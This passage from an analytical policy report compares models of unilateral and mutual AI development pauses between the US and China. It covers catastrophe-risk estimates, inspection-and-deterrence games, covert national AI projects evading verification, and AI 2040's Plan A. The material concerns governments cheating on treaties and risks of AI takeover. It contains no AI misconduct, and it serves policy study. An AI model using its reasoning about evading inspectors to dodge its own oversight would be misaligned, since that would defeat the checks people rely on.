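The pause that gives all compute to customers is the simplest to enforce, since inspectors don't have to tell safety research from capability research. Lifland and colleagues suggest it as a stopgap. But it does less good than the other pause. Under first-arrival closure, its pause value is 9 points, compared with 51 for the other. Safety learning gets no compute, so it runs at half its usual speed, and the leader loses its lead.

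The two rules at the bottom of the table produce worse outcomes than a race. With the follower left out, the risk ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models (the "R&D-model lag") lowers it to 68%. But both rules slow development late in the takeoff, when capability and hazard are high. In Gan's ceilings paper, full-speed development doesn't exceed the ceiling until month 13. From then on, the leader must move slowly through the most dangerous part of the index, while the follower catches up with no ceiling and less safety knowledge. The follower's contribution rises from 13 points to 47.

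Lifland and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They criticise fixed compute shares because most of the extra time comes at low capability levels, and they think time is most valuable later, when the risk is highest and smarter AIs can help with alignment. They allow that delay at lower levels might be better if defences against theft and distillation are weak, which is the situation Gan models.

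Three details of the comparison favour Gan's side. Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every capability level, which removes much of the reason for waiting. In Gan's single-country calculations, the ceiling lowers the risk by 10.5 percentage points on that assumption, but by 65 points if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff. Gan also keeps the ceiling fixed, whereas Lifland and colleagues would relax it if China accelerated. Finally, Gan uses a lag of 21 months, more than twice the nine months that Lifland and colleagues give as an example. The 97% and 87% figures are good evidence that a rule that looks safe within one country can be dangerous internationally, but weaker evidence against the proposals as Lifland and colleagues wrote them.

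Moving extremely slowly doesn't work either. If the leader advances at a steady pace ν, the gap settles towards (ν − a)/δ, so the leader keeps its lead indefinitely only if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the full model, Gan estimates that this requires the leader to put about 0.86% of its compute into research. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. At 0.85%, the leader stays just ahead until it finishes at month 47, but the follower draws level at that moment, after a very long time at dangerous capability levels. The 0.85% rule therefore leaves a 67% risk under first-arrival closure, nearly all of it from the follower.

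Under independent closure, however, the same 67% is the lowest figure in the table. A slow leader gives the follower less to copy and more time to build its own safety knowledge, and these effects matter most when nothing will stop the follower at the end. So someone who doubts that the winner can end the danger should prefer a long, severe slowdown to a one-year pause, while someone who believes it can should prefer the pause.

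Gan also calculates the best constant research share when safety research stays at 5% of compute. With no foreign rival, the best share is 0.06% and the risk is 6%. With the follower racing, a share that low lets the follower overtake after about 14 months. The best share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, which raises the risk to 57%. The increase is one measure of the risk added by having a single important country outside the agreement.

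All these results treat the leader's companies as one developer under one rule. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, relaxes that assumption and finds that when one company slows down, its competitors slow down less, so overall risk falls by less than it would under a limit that applied to all of them. A voluntary pause by a single American company would therefore do less than the table suggests, even before any foreign response.

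### Slowing the follower

The leader's government could also try to lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower. Export controls on chips would slow the follower's own research, and better security at the leader's companies would slow diffusion. In the constant-speed formula, a small percentage cut in own research lengthens the catch-up time by that percentage of the raw lead. The same cut in diffusion lengthens it by that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

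Gan runs larger changes through the full model, under first-arrival closure.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Risk with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 | 28% | 24% |
| Own research slowed by 25% | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 25% | 18% |

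Halving diffusion helps the most, and more than half of its 11-point benefit comes from letting the leader pause for 15 months instead of 12. The gains are modest for such drastic measures. Halving diffusion extends the pause by only about three months because the follower's own research keeps accelerating. Gan does not cover what the measures would cost or whether any government could carry them out.

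Lifland and colleagues think security matters more than this, because American companies are currently far from able to keep out a determined state. If China can steal a finished AI model, a racing leader has hardly any lead at the capability levels that matter, and slowing down while improving security might even lengthen it. In Gan's model, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month and never closes it all at once through theft, so the model can't show that benefit.

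The leader wants the follower to have its safety research, which helps a great deal under independent closure, but not its capability research. The two will be hard to separate if, as Lifland and colleagues expect, most research is a mixture of both.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. Its inputs come from three kinds of source.

| Status | Inputs |
|---|---|
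| AI Futures Project judgments | Takeoff of 18 months at full speed; 75% risk at full speed; 40% risk under a regime of assessed and capped risk; lead of 4 to 8 months, which Gan sets at 6; catch-up time of 12 months |
| Gan's assumptions | Compute doubles every 6 months; pace grows with the square root of compute; better models speed up research tenfold; 50% of compute in capability research and 5% in safety; half of the hazard is state hazard; three quarters of it comes in the upper half of the index; follower's safety learning is half the leader's; the closure rule |
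| Fitted to the judgments | Speed of the leader's research; scale of the hazard; productivity of safety research; speed of the follower's own research; rate of diffusion |

The diffusion share of 81% and the 1.7% compute equivalence belong to none of these rows, because they follow from the fit.

The judgments are tentative. Lifland and colleagues gave the takeoff length and the two risk figures "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. The lead and the catch-up time are their own rough estimates.

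At least one of the assumptions looks doubtful too. The model assigns 55% of compute to the two kinds of research combined, which leaves 45% for customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), another companion paper, cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If that is typical, a pause frees more compute for safety research than the model assumes, though diminishing returns would keep the extra learning small.

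The starting risk matters much more. If one country's full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a race between the two countries carries a 28% risk under first-arrival closure, so a pause could lower the risk by at most 28 percentage points.

In Gan's model, a pause reduces risk less when the takeoff is slower. With a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, a race carries an 87% risk under first-arrival closure. The leader does best to pause at about month 15, which lowers the risk to 49%. That is a reduction of 38 points, compared with 51 for the 18-month takeoff. The longest pause that keeps the lead is still about twelve months, because Gan doubles the length of the takeoff but holds the catch-up time at the start fixed. A 36-month takeoff is well within the range of the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Their medians run from 9 to 18 months, but they give a one-in-ten chance of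 a takeoff longer than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast.

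## A two-country pause when either side can cheat in secret

So far, the follower in Gan's model has promised nothing and races in the open. If it signs an agreement instead, the leader no longer faces a rival that is openly catching up, but each government has to worry that the other is advancing in secret. In the second half of the paper, Gan examines when compliance would be in each government's interest, given what cheating would gain and how likely the other side is to find out in time, rather than assuming a probability of compliance.

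### What a kept agreement would be worth

In a mutual pause, both countries stop capability research but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays fixed while both learn. If both comply, a 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. A 24-month pause lowers it to about 7%, a 36-month pause to 2.3%, and a 48-month pause to 1.5%.

In this model, the 27% is only about two percentage points better than the 29% that the leader gets by pausing alone for a year. The main benefit of the follower's signature is that it allows a longer pause, because a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead.

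All four figures assume first-arrival closure, under which the danger from both countries ends as soon as either finishes its takeoff. If the follower's programme instead runs to completion later, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% risk, against 99% for a race, so the pause value drops from 73 points to 20. Longer takeoffs also weaken the result. With a takeoff of 36 months at full speed, the risk under first-arrival closure is 26% after a two-year pause and 10% after a three-year one. Nearly nine points of that 10% come from the follower, whose safety research is slower.

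These are values of PH, the risk if a pause holds. The agreement game is about whether it would.

### The four payoffs

In the game, the two governments make their choices at public review dates, and Gan analyses a single round of choices, or *review block*, at a time. A government can go on pausing or launch a covert project, which it then can't stop. Each country has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Symbol | Payoff |
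|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival doesn't answer in time (a breakout) | T | 3.2 |
| Both pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | S | 0.6 |

Gan builds these numbers from simpler ones. Surviving is worth 1 to a country, and strategic control of the future is worth another 4, which the two countries split evenly unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So

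C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan chose every one of these inputs for illustration, and concedes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

The ordering T > C > R > S makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Without inspections, a government does better by advancing whether the other side pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, though each would get 2.5 if both paused. Each country's gain of 1.5 from cooperation consists of 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs.

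Inspections can change the outcome if they work quickly enough. The *response window* is the time a compliant country has to detect and answer a secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. Arms control has long used a similar test. According to the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* on the US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, verification was meant to detect militarily significant violations "in time to respond as necessary".

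In the game, a finding of cheating inside the window lets the compliant country restart its own programme, and both countries then get the race payoff. A later finding changes nothing. The threat to restart must also be believable, and it is here because the compliant country gets 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from continuing to wait.

### How much monitoring is enough

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the rate at which inspectors would find an existing covert project, in findings per month. If the window is w months long, the chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). A government that cheats while the other complies can therefore expect

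e^(−mw)·T + (1 − e^(−mw))·R

and it complies if C is at least as large. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the deterrence bound:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. A shorter window needs more monitoring to offset the same temptation.

The second bound comes from the cost. Monitoring at intensity m costs each country η·m, with η set at 27, and a government signs only if cooperation after this cost still beats racing. That gives the participation bound:

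m ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.0556

A level of monitoring can satisfy both bounds only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the *critical window*. If the window is shorter, any inspection regime strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it.

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader, so the window is 12 months and deterrence takes 0.0319 findings a month. On average, inspectors would take 31 months to find a covert project. Within the 12 months that matter, they would find it 32% of the time. **The other 68% of the time, the breakout succeeds.**

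A 32% chance of getting caught and falling back to 1.0 is just enough to deter a government, because it makes cheating for a payoff of 3.2 no better than a certain 2.5. A government can therefore be deterred even though it would have a 68% chance of getting away with cheating. That 68% is (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 1.5/2.2, so it depends only on the payoffs. Better inspectors wouldn't lower it, because both governments prefer the cheapest monitoring that deters and would respond by buying less monitoring.

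The two countries could agree to pay for more detection than the minimum, but not much more. At the participation bound, which is the most either country would pay for, the chance of catching a covert project within the first 12-month window is only 49%. Holding the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times that bound.

An analyst estimating the value of a pause could easily misuse this result. If both governments calculate as the game assumes, neither cheats and the low detection rate doesn't matter. If a faction runs a project without its government's approval, or a leader values control more than the inspectors thought, somebody does cheat, with better than even odds of success. The game provides no probability for such cases. Even calculating governments might not cooperate, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium (a pair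 of choices from which neither side gains by departing alone) after both have signed, and if each expects the other to cheat, both will. "Supportable", in Gan's usage, means that mutual compliance is also an equilibrium and that both governments would sign up to it.

### Why the agreement has a clock

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. A covert project that starts in the second year begins from the same capability as one that starts on the first day, but it has more compute, so it takes less time to reach the leader's frozen level. Gan calculates how much less time it takes and how this affects the agreement.

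| Months into the pause | Follower's response window | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The alternative, racing, has a payoff of 1.0. Cooperation can no longer be sustained from month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would find it worthwhile.

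The leader's visible lead is the same as on the first day, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the follower could erase it. A fixed standard for inspectors fails for the same reason. For example, a promise to detect any covert project within ten months is adequate at the start but too slow for a project launched at month 12, because the follower then catches up after 8.61 months.

The 18.9-month figure assumes that both sides planned a 36-month pause. The planned length matters because the follower can break out only by catching up while the leader is still paused. In a planned 24-month pause, a project launched after about month 16 or 17 would not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, and up to that launch date the window stays above 6.89 months. The same arithmetic suggests that Gan's baseline can sustain a pause for its full length if it is planned to last up to about 26 months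 (18.9 plus 6.9). Gan mentions an earlier restart as one remedy but doesn't give this figure. The figure is also incomplete, because the game assigns no value to late cheating that gains ground without catching up.

If that is right, the clock removes little of the pause's benefit in the baseline. Losing the third year raises the risk from 2.3% to about 7%, a small increase compared with the 73-point reduction from the first two years. With the slower takeoff, losing that year raises the risk more, from 10% to 26%.

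In the model, the clock runs only because compute grows, so an agreement that froze both countries' stocks of chips would stop it. *AI Breakout Time*, a 2026 forum essay, proposes something similar, borrowing from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which was designed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. Negotiators would first choose how long a skilled cheat should need to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI, then set limits on models and chips to match. If someone published a more efficient algorithm, the overseers would tighten the limits, even ordering companies to destroy the strongest permitted models.

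The essay recommends a breakout time of two to three years because nobody can predict AI progress precisely, and having one year instead of an expected three is survivable, while having four months instead of an expected year may not be. By that standard, Gan's 12-month window is too short from the first day. But Gan's window ends when the follower draws level with the frozen leader, while the essay's ends when AI can take over or help people carry out mass-casualty attacks.

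Gan's choice of finishing line is open to question. In the model, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader notices nothing and waits out all 36 months, the follower overtakes. But it then has nobody to copy and its own research is slow, so when the leader restarts on schedule, it passes the follower again and completes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. A breakout is a disaster for the leader only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it before either country finishes. As Gan acknowledges, if the prize goes to whoever finishes first, this follower does not win it by cheating, and inspectors have much less to deter.

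### What moves the date

Gan varies one input at a time and keeps the planned pause at 36 months, except when testing a longer one.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The compliant country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| It needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
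| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace instead of 13% | 8.0 |
| It runs at 42% | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | never |
| Equal compute and capability; a 6-month lead is decisive | never |
| Equal compute and capability; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
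| Leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research under the agreement | 25.5 |

(At month 31.8 the remaining pause is too short for a breakout, so half-price monitoring supports the agreement for as long as the game applies.)

The cost of monitoring matters most among the terms negotiators could influence. Doubling it prevents an agreement from the outset, because the critical window rises to 13.8 months and the actual window starts at 12. Each month a compliant country needs to restart its programme also shortens the actual window by a month, and the first such month brings the final date forward by about four months.

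The rows on the follower's own research are the most worrying. If China's own research runs at 33% to 45% of the American pace, as the published compute estimates imply, the last supportable month falls between month 8 and about month 2. By the arithmetic above, the longest pause that stays supportable throughout would be roughly 9 to 15 months, and most of the advantage of a mutual pause over a unilateral one comes after the first year.

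With a follower that copies nothing, the window starts shorter and shrinks faster, because the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows. After 24 months of pause, this window is 28% of its original length, compared with 48% for the baseline follower.

When the two countries start level, the window as Gan defines it disappears. Any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, and no finite amount of monitoring deters that. Gan instead asks how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is supportable, but if the cheating country must complete the full 18-month takeoff, cooperation lasts until month 22.8.

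The leader might also cheat. The baseline assumes a fixed 12-month window for the leader, which is generous because the leader's chips also multiply. If the leader's window shrinks in the same way, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the date falls to month 12.4.

A larger expected share of control for the leader also makes cooperation harder to support, because the follower has less to gain from cooperating while a breakout is worth as much to it as before. The leader's head start would probably win it more than half of the control in a race, and the game gives each country the same share under cooperation as in a race. If the leader's share is 60%, cooperation is supportable only through month 2.9.

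Requiring matched safety research has the opposite effect. The follower must do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In the simulation, this cuts the risk under a compliant 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk under cooperation, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. Because the agreement is worth more, cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay for more monitoring.

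Inspecting a safety programme also costs money, but the term still lengthens the agreement if it raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%. The practical obstacle is that an inspector who can't tell safety research from capability research could certify a covert project as compliant.

### If the danger is greater, or smaller

The game's risks of 10%, 20% and 40% are meant to reflect how governments see the stakes. They are much lower than in the simulation, where a race carries a risk of 80%. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, the supportable period shrinks to between month 6.1 and month 10.4, although one might expect greater danger to make cooperation easier.

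The pause starts late because the leader's threat to restart development isn't believable while the risk is too high. At 40% risk, restarting recovers strategic control worth 1.2, discounted for the chance that nobody survives, and adds 0.8 in costs and danger. At 80% risk, the same control is worth only 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 in development costs alone. A leader who discovered a covert project would then rather keep waiting, and since the follower can work this out, no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable.

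A much lower danger is no better for the agreement. If one country's takeoff carries only a 25% risk at full speed, the leader would restart without hesitation, but the countries would gain little from cooperating. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can be supported only through month 0.1. Halving that cost extends it to month 5.3.

In all these results the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, but some authors think that greater danger changes the game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that being the only side to build superintelligence is attractive only if that side would probably survive it. Above a certain level of risk, the game becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause as long as the other does, but racing is still the best response to a rival that races.

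The essay puts the crossover at a risk of W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. The risk has to exceed 50% if the two are equally large, but only 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, which the essay calls a fairly conservative assumption.

In Gan's model, too, T falls below C if a lone secret advance is risky enough, but the threshold is 34% and Gan assumes a risk of 20%. Relative to the payoff of cooperating, Gan's inputs make catastrophe about twice as bad as an unanswered breakout is good. With the essay's nine-to-one ratio, the threshold would be 10%, and at Gan's 20% risk no government would want to cheat on a partner it trusted. The disagreement over whether a pause needs deterrence therefore depends largely on this ratio, for which neither author has data.

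A reader of the essay gave a reason to doubt the high ratio. The reader argued that rapid superintelligence could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, and that leaders consider their own survival when they make decisions. The essay's author replied that government leaders mostly don't think about life extension yet.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more detailed model. Two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The *cost of uncontrolled AI* is a multiple of the value of winning safely. That cost and the gap between the states determine which of four cases applies: both states race, each pauses whatever the other does, each pauses only if it trusts the other to, or the leader pauses and the state behind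 it races.

Suppose that the winner takes everything, the two states are exactly level, and technological uncertainty is 0.1, the lower of the two values plotted. Under the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is then stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state would pause even if its rival raced. For a state far behind, the threshold for a stable mutual pause rises towards 4.2, because racing is its only realistic hope of winning.

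This result suggests that the follower is the harder country to satisfy, as it is in Gan's game when the leader expects more than half of the control. But a "pausing" state in this model can still win, more slowly and without risk, so the choice resembles very careful development more than a halt. The model also has no inspections and no secrecy. Roussel and colleagues list its other simplifications, including a single decision and only two players. They think the room for a moratorium is limited at present but argue that it is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These show that concern has spread, but they are weak evidence of how a government would weigh catastrophe against winning.

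Verification is still necessary in a stag hunt, because a government that suspects its partner of cheating will want to race. Inspectors have to reassure each side that the other is complying, but they no longer have to make cheating unprofitable.

### When pacing and racing are both stable

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* derives whether the two sides want to restrain themselves, rather than assuming it. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that care only about their own profits, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of full development speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

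Two other numbers matter. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The risk enters through an *effective hazard*, which is the constant level of danger that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, danger. The main theorem compares this hazard with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
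- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is what a firm gains when both race instead of pacing. Both grow faster by 1 − g, and each benefits from its own progress but suffers from the other's. If the danger is smaller than this gain, a firm can do better by racing than under permanent pacing, whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff leaves out β because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth without a matching slowdown from its rival, which is worthwhile only if the danger is greater.

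In the middle range, both firms would rather pace together from a level start, but neither can bring this about by slowing down first. For one set of parameters in this range, if a firm with a small lead expects its rival to race regardless, it earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing on and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival draws level. This small difference is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing, but a race can still occur when safety research is almost as fast as full-speed development.

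Secrecy enters as a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that stops pacing builds up a lead during the delay and keeps it even after the rival responds. In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is below some maximum. (The proof also needs the hazard never to exceed the upper cutoff.)

How long a delay the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the hazard. If the hazard is constant above the safety level, the paper's illustrative values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) give hazard cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. The maximum delay is zero at a hazard of 0.5, about 0.2 at 0.7, and about 0.6 at 0.9, in the model's arbitrary time units. At a hazard of 1.0 or above, pacing survives any delay.

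Great danger therefore supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but undermines it in Gan's. In both, it can make a country or firm unwilling to race in response to cheating, which removes a threat that could deter cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't need that threat above the upper cutoff, because each would rather keep pacing even if nobody punished it for speeding up, whereas Gan's follower still wants to cheat. In both models, the danger a cheater brings on itself is crucial, and Gan's baseline makes that danger fairly small.

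Faster detection doesn't always help, either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop permanently, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium when detection is slow, but when it is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, under a technical condition on long-run payoffs. However, each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and fast detection makes waiting more attractive.

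The tension is sharpest when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. Faster detection can then eliminate the immediate-stopping equilibrium, and still faster detection can restore it. This doesn't happen in Gan's game, because both countries start out paused. The result matters for how a pause begins, when each government wants proof that the other's data centres are idle before it idles its own.

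### What the game leaves out

The most obvious objection to the agreement game is that its payoffs are arbitrary. Gan replies that the payoffs and monitoring cost determine when the window closes, but that it shrinks because compute grows. In every variation that begins with a window, the window is shorter after 24 months than at the start. This is a fair defence of the direction of the effect, but it doesn't support the specific figure of month 18.9, which Gan describes as a conditional boundary and not an estimate of how long a treaty would last.

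Inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm, and both governments believe whatever they find. Real inspectors would make mistakes, and the prescribed response to a finding is to resume racing. If false findings arrived at a rate of one per hundred months (an invented figure), the chance of at least one within two years would be 21%. Governments could demand stronger evidence before acting, but gathering it would use up part of the window. Gan lists false and private findings among the omissions that could make agreement harder.

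The game also treats each review date separately, so the two governments don't renegotiate terms or remember what happened last time. Gan argues that repetition could make agreement easier, because a government that cheats today gives up future cooperation. That is a standard result for relationships with no fixed end. Here, though, both sides can estimate when cooperation will stop being sustainable. As that date approaches, they have less future cooperation to lose, so repetition might also encourage one of them to cheat first.

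Compute in the model grows on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the governments do. In practice, it might grow more slowly if companies barred from training stronger models bought fewer chips, or faster if a government stockpiled chips for the end of the pause.

Two other simplifications make the dates later than they should be. In the model, a finding on the last day of the window restores the compliant country's position as fully as one on the first day, although by then the cheating country has nearly caught up. Disasters also happen only at the end of a review block, so the cheating country never makes an early gain that a later finding can't reverse. Gan notes that allowing for interim catastrophe and for discounting would raise the monitoring needed for deterrence, so the dates in the table are the latest possible for a given temptation to cheat.

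## AI 2040's Plan A: a covert project and the risk of deal breakdown

Plan A estimates the probability that someone cheats and the probability that the agreement collapses, whereas Gan's agreement game shows only when cheating would be advantageous.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is a long slowdown with two pauses. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments intervene before then. They halt frontier development for a while, take joint control of the supply of new chips, and move nearly all existing chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. Development then resumes under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. Companies publish their research methods but keep their model weights secret. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses again, when AI matches the best human experts, and uses that AI to work on alignment. Superintelligence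 follows in 2040.

Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote Plan A, according to the forum discussion *ai 2040 plan a thread*. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group gives the plan or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Larsen and Dean also wrote the proposal to reallocate compute, and Lifland and Halstead worked on the pacing proposals that supplied the judgments used to fit Gan's model. Because of this overlap, agreement among these works is weaker evidence than agreement among independent works would be.

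### How much compute China could divert

In the plan's supplement on covert projects, one co-author estimates how much computing power a competent Chinese effort could divert if it began a year before the deal. He assumes the United States enforces the deal competently and counts only what China could take without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of a violation. His 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. A second co-author gives the median as roughly 0.5%.

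These estimates describe what China could hide if it tried, not how likely it is to try. The second co-author thinks the chance of either country attempting a significant covert project may be low, and that an American project could probably divert a similar share, though the team has studied the American case less.

Several other percentages appear alongside the 0.5%, but they are shares of different quantities. The table converts them to H100e using the scenario's world total of 200 million at the start of 2029.

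| Estimate | Share of what | Size in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Median for a competent Chinese project | 0.5% of world AI compute | 1 million |
| 80% interval for the same project | 0.1% to 1.4% of world AI compute | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| Covert project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% of world AI compute, or 0.5% of the compute used for AI research | 500,000 |
| Chips that inspectors fail to trace, if the share applies worldwide | 1.5% of the world's chips | 3 million |
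| The same, if the share applies only to China | 1.5% of China's chips | 450,000, if China holds 15% of the total |

In the scenario's branch, about half of the 200 million H100e goes to AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 has about 0.5% of the research compute. That figure is easy to mistake for the median estimate, but the project has only 0.25% of total compute, which is half the median.

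One reader of the supplement reported a median of 1.5 million H100e. That matches the 0.5% figure if the world's stock grows by half, to 300 million, between early 2029 and the start of the deal. A co-author noted that the 1.5 million is not adjusted for detection.

The 1.5% comes from an Astral Codex Ten post, which reports that the team expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The post first applies this share to all chips and then to China's chips alone, and the two readings differ more than sixfold. Since 1.5% is close to the top of the supplement's interval, it may be a cautious upper limit, but either way it is a poor substitute for the median.

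### Why the project would be slow

The scenario's covert project seems to reach top-expert AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post worked out these dates and could not understand why a secret programme would need more than ten years, since a full-speed race would be about a year from superintelligence when the deal takes effect. One of the plan's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have much less of it.

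Gan's rule that research pace grows with the square root of compute gives a rough check on this. The project has 500,000 H100e, about 1/200 of the roughly 100 million for AI research worldwide. The square root of 200 is about 14, so a year of work at racing speed would take the project about 14 years, which puts the finish in 2044.

The team has its own, more detailed model, so the match may be a coincidence. But the rule is useful for seeing how much the delay depends on the project's size. At the median of 0.5% of world compute, the year of work takes 10 years. It takes 22 years at the bottom of the 80% interval and 6 at the top. Astral Codex Ten says that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need well over a decade, but the square-root rule gives about 6 years. The delay is also proportional to the work left when the deal begins, so if a race would have needed two years instead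 of one, all these times would double.

In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can take over the companies' coding. One co-author thinks covert projects would be even less worrying if the deal began earlier, but much more worrying if it began after AI could take over the coding, because less work would remain.

The rule leaves out at least two things. Chips wear out, and a critic of the plan put their working life at about five years, so a project that can't replace them will shrink. But the project can also copy what everybody else discovers, which would help it.

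Another reader objected that comparing the project with the rest of the world is the wrong test. If a human brain does roughly a petaflop (a million billion calculations) per second, 1.5 million H100e could match the computation of more than a million brains. A project with a good enough algorithm might then build superintelligence however many chips its rivals had. A co-author replied that the plan restrains algorithms and lets compute grow for this reason, since algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. The reader then asked what would stop the project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed to ban. The plan can only slow this down, by limiting the chips the project has for testing new ideas.

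The second co-author's overall estimate is a 20% chance that, in the first ten years, a covert project overtakes the deal or is on track to overtake it and forces the members to act. This seems high for a project that needs over a decade, may never start, and would probably be caught if it did. If the chance of a serious attempt were 40% (an invented figure), half of all attempts would have to get that far. Part of the explanation is that the estimate includes projects that are only on track to overtake the deal. The rest is presumably an allowance for the model being wrong about the project's size or about a breakthrough in algorithms. The 20% is a personal judgment, not an output of the compute model.

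### What a covert project could copy

The same co-author estimated how much of the world's AI progress would reach covert projects under three levels of openness. He calls this progress "leaked", but as this report uses the terms, it is diffusion rather than leakage.

Under *total research transparency*, which Plan A recommends, companies publish all their training code and algorithms and protect only model weights and some data. Under *filtered transparency*, a select group of auditors and researchers works in isolation and passes on safety findings that the governments have agreed to release. Under *algorithmic security*, the researchers also work in isolation but share almost nothing with the outside world.

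| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and data progress, labelled "defended" | 67% | 47% | 14% |
| Model weights defended | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Progress from algorithms and data / from training compute | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Total progress that covert projects can use | 38% | 24% | 7% |
| Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world | 90% | 40% | 0% |

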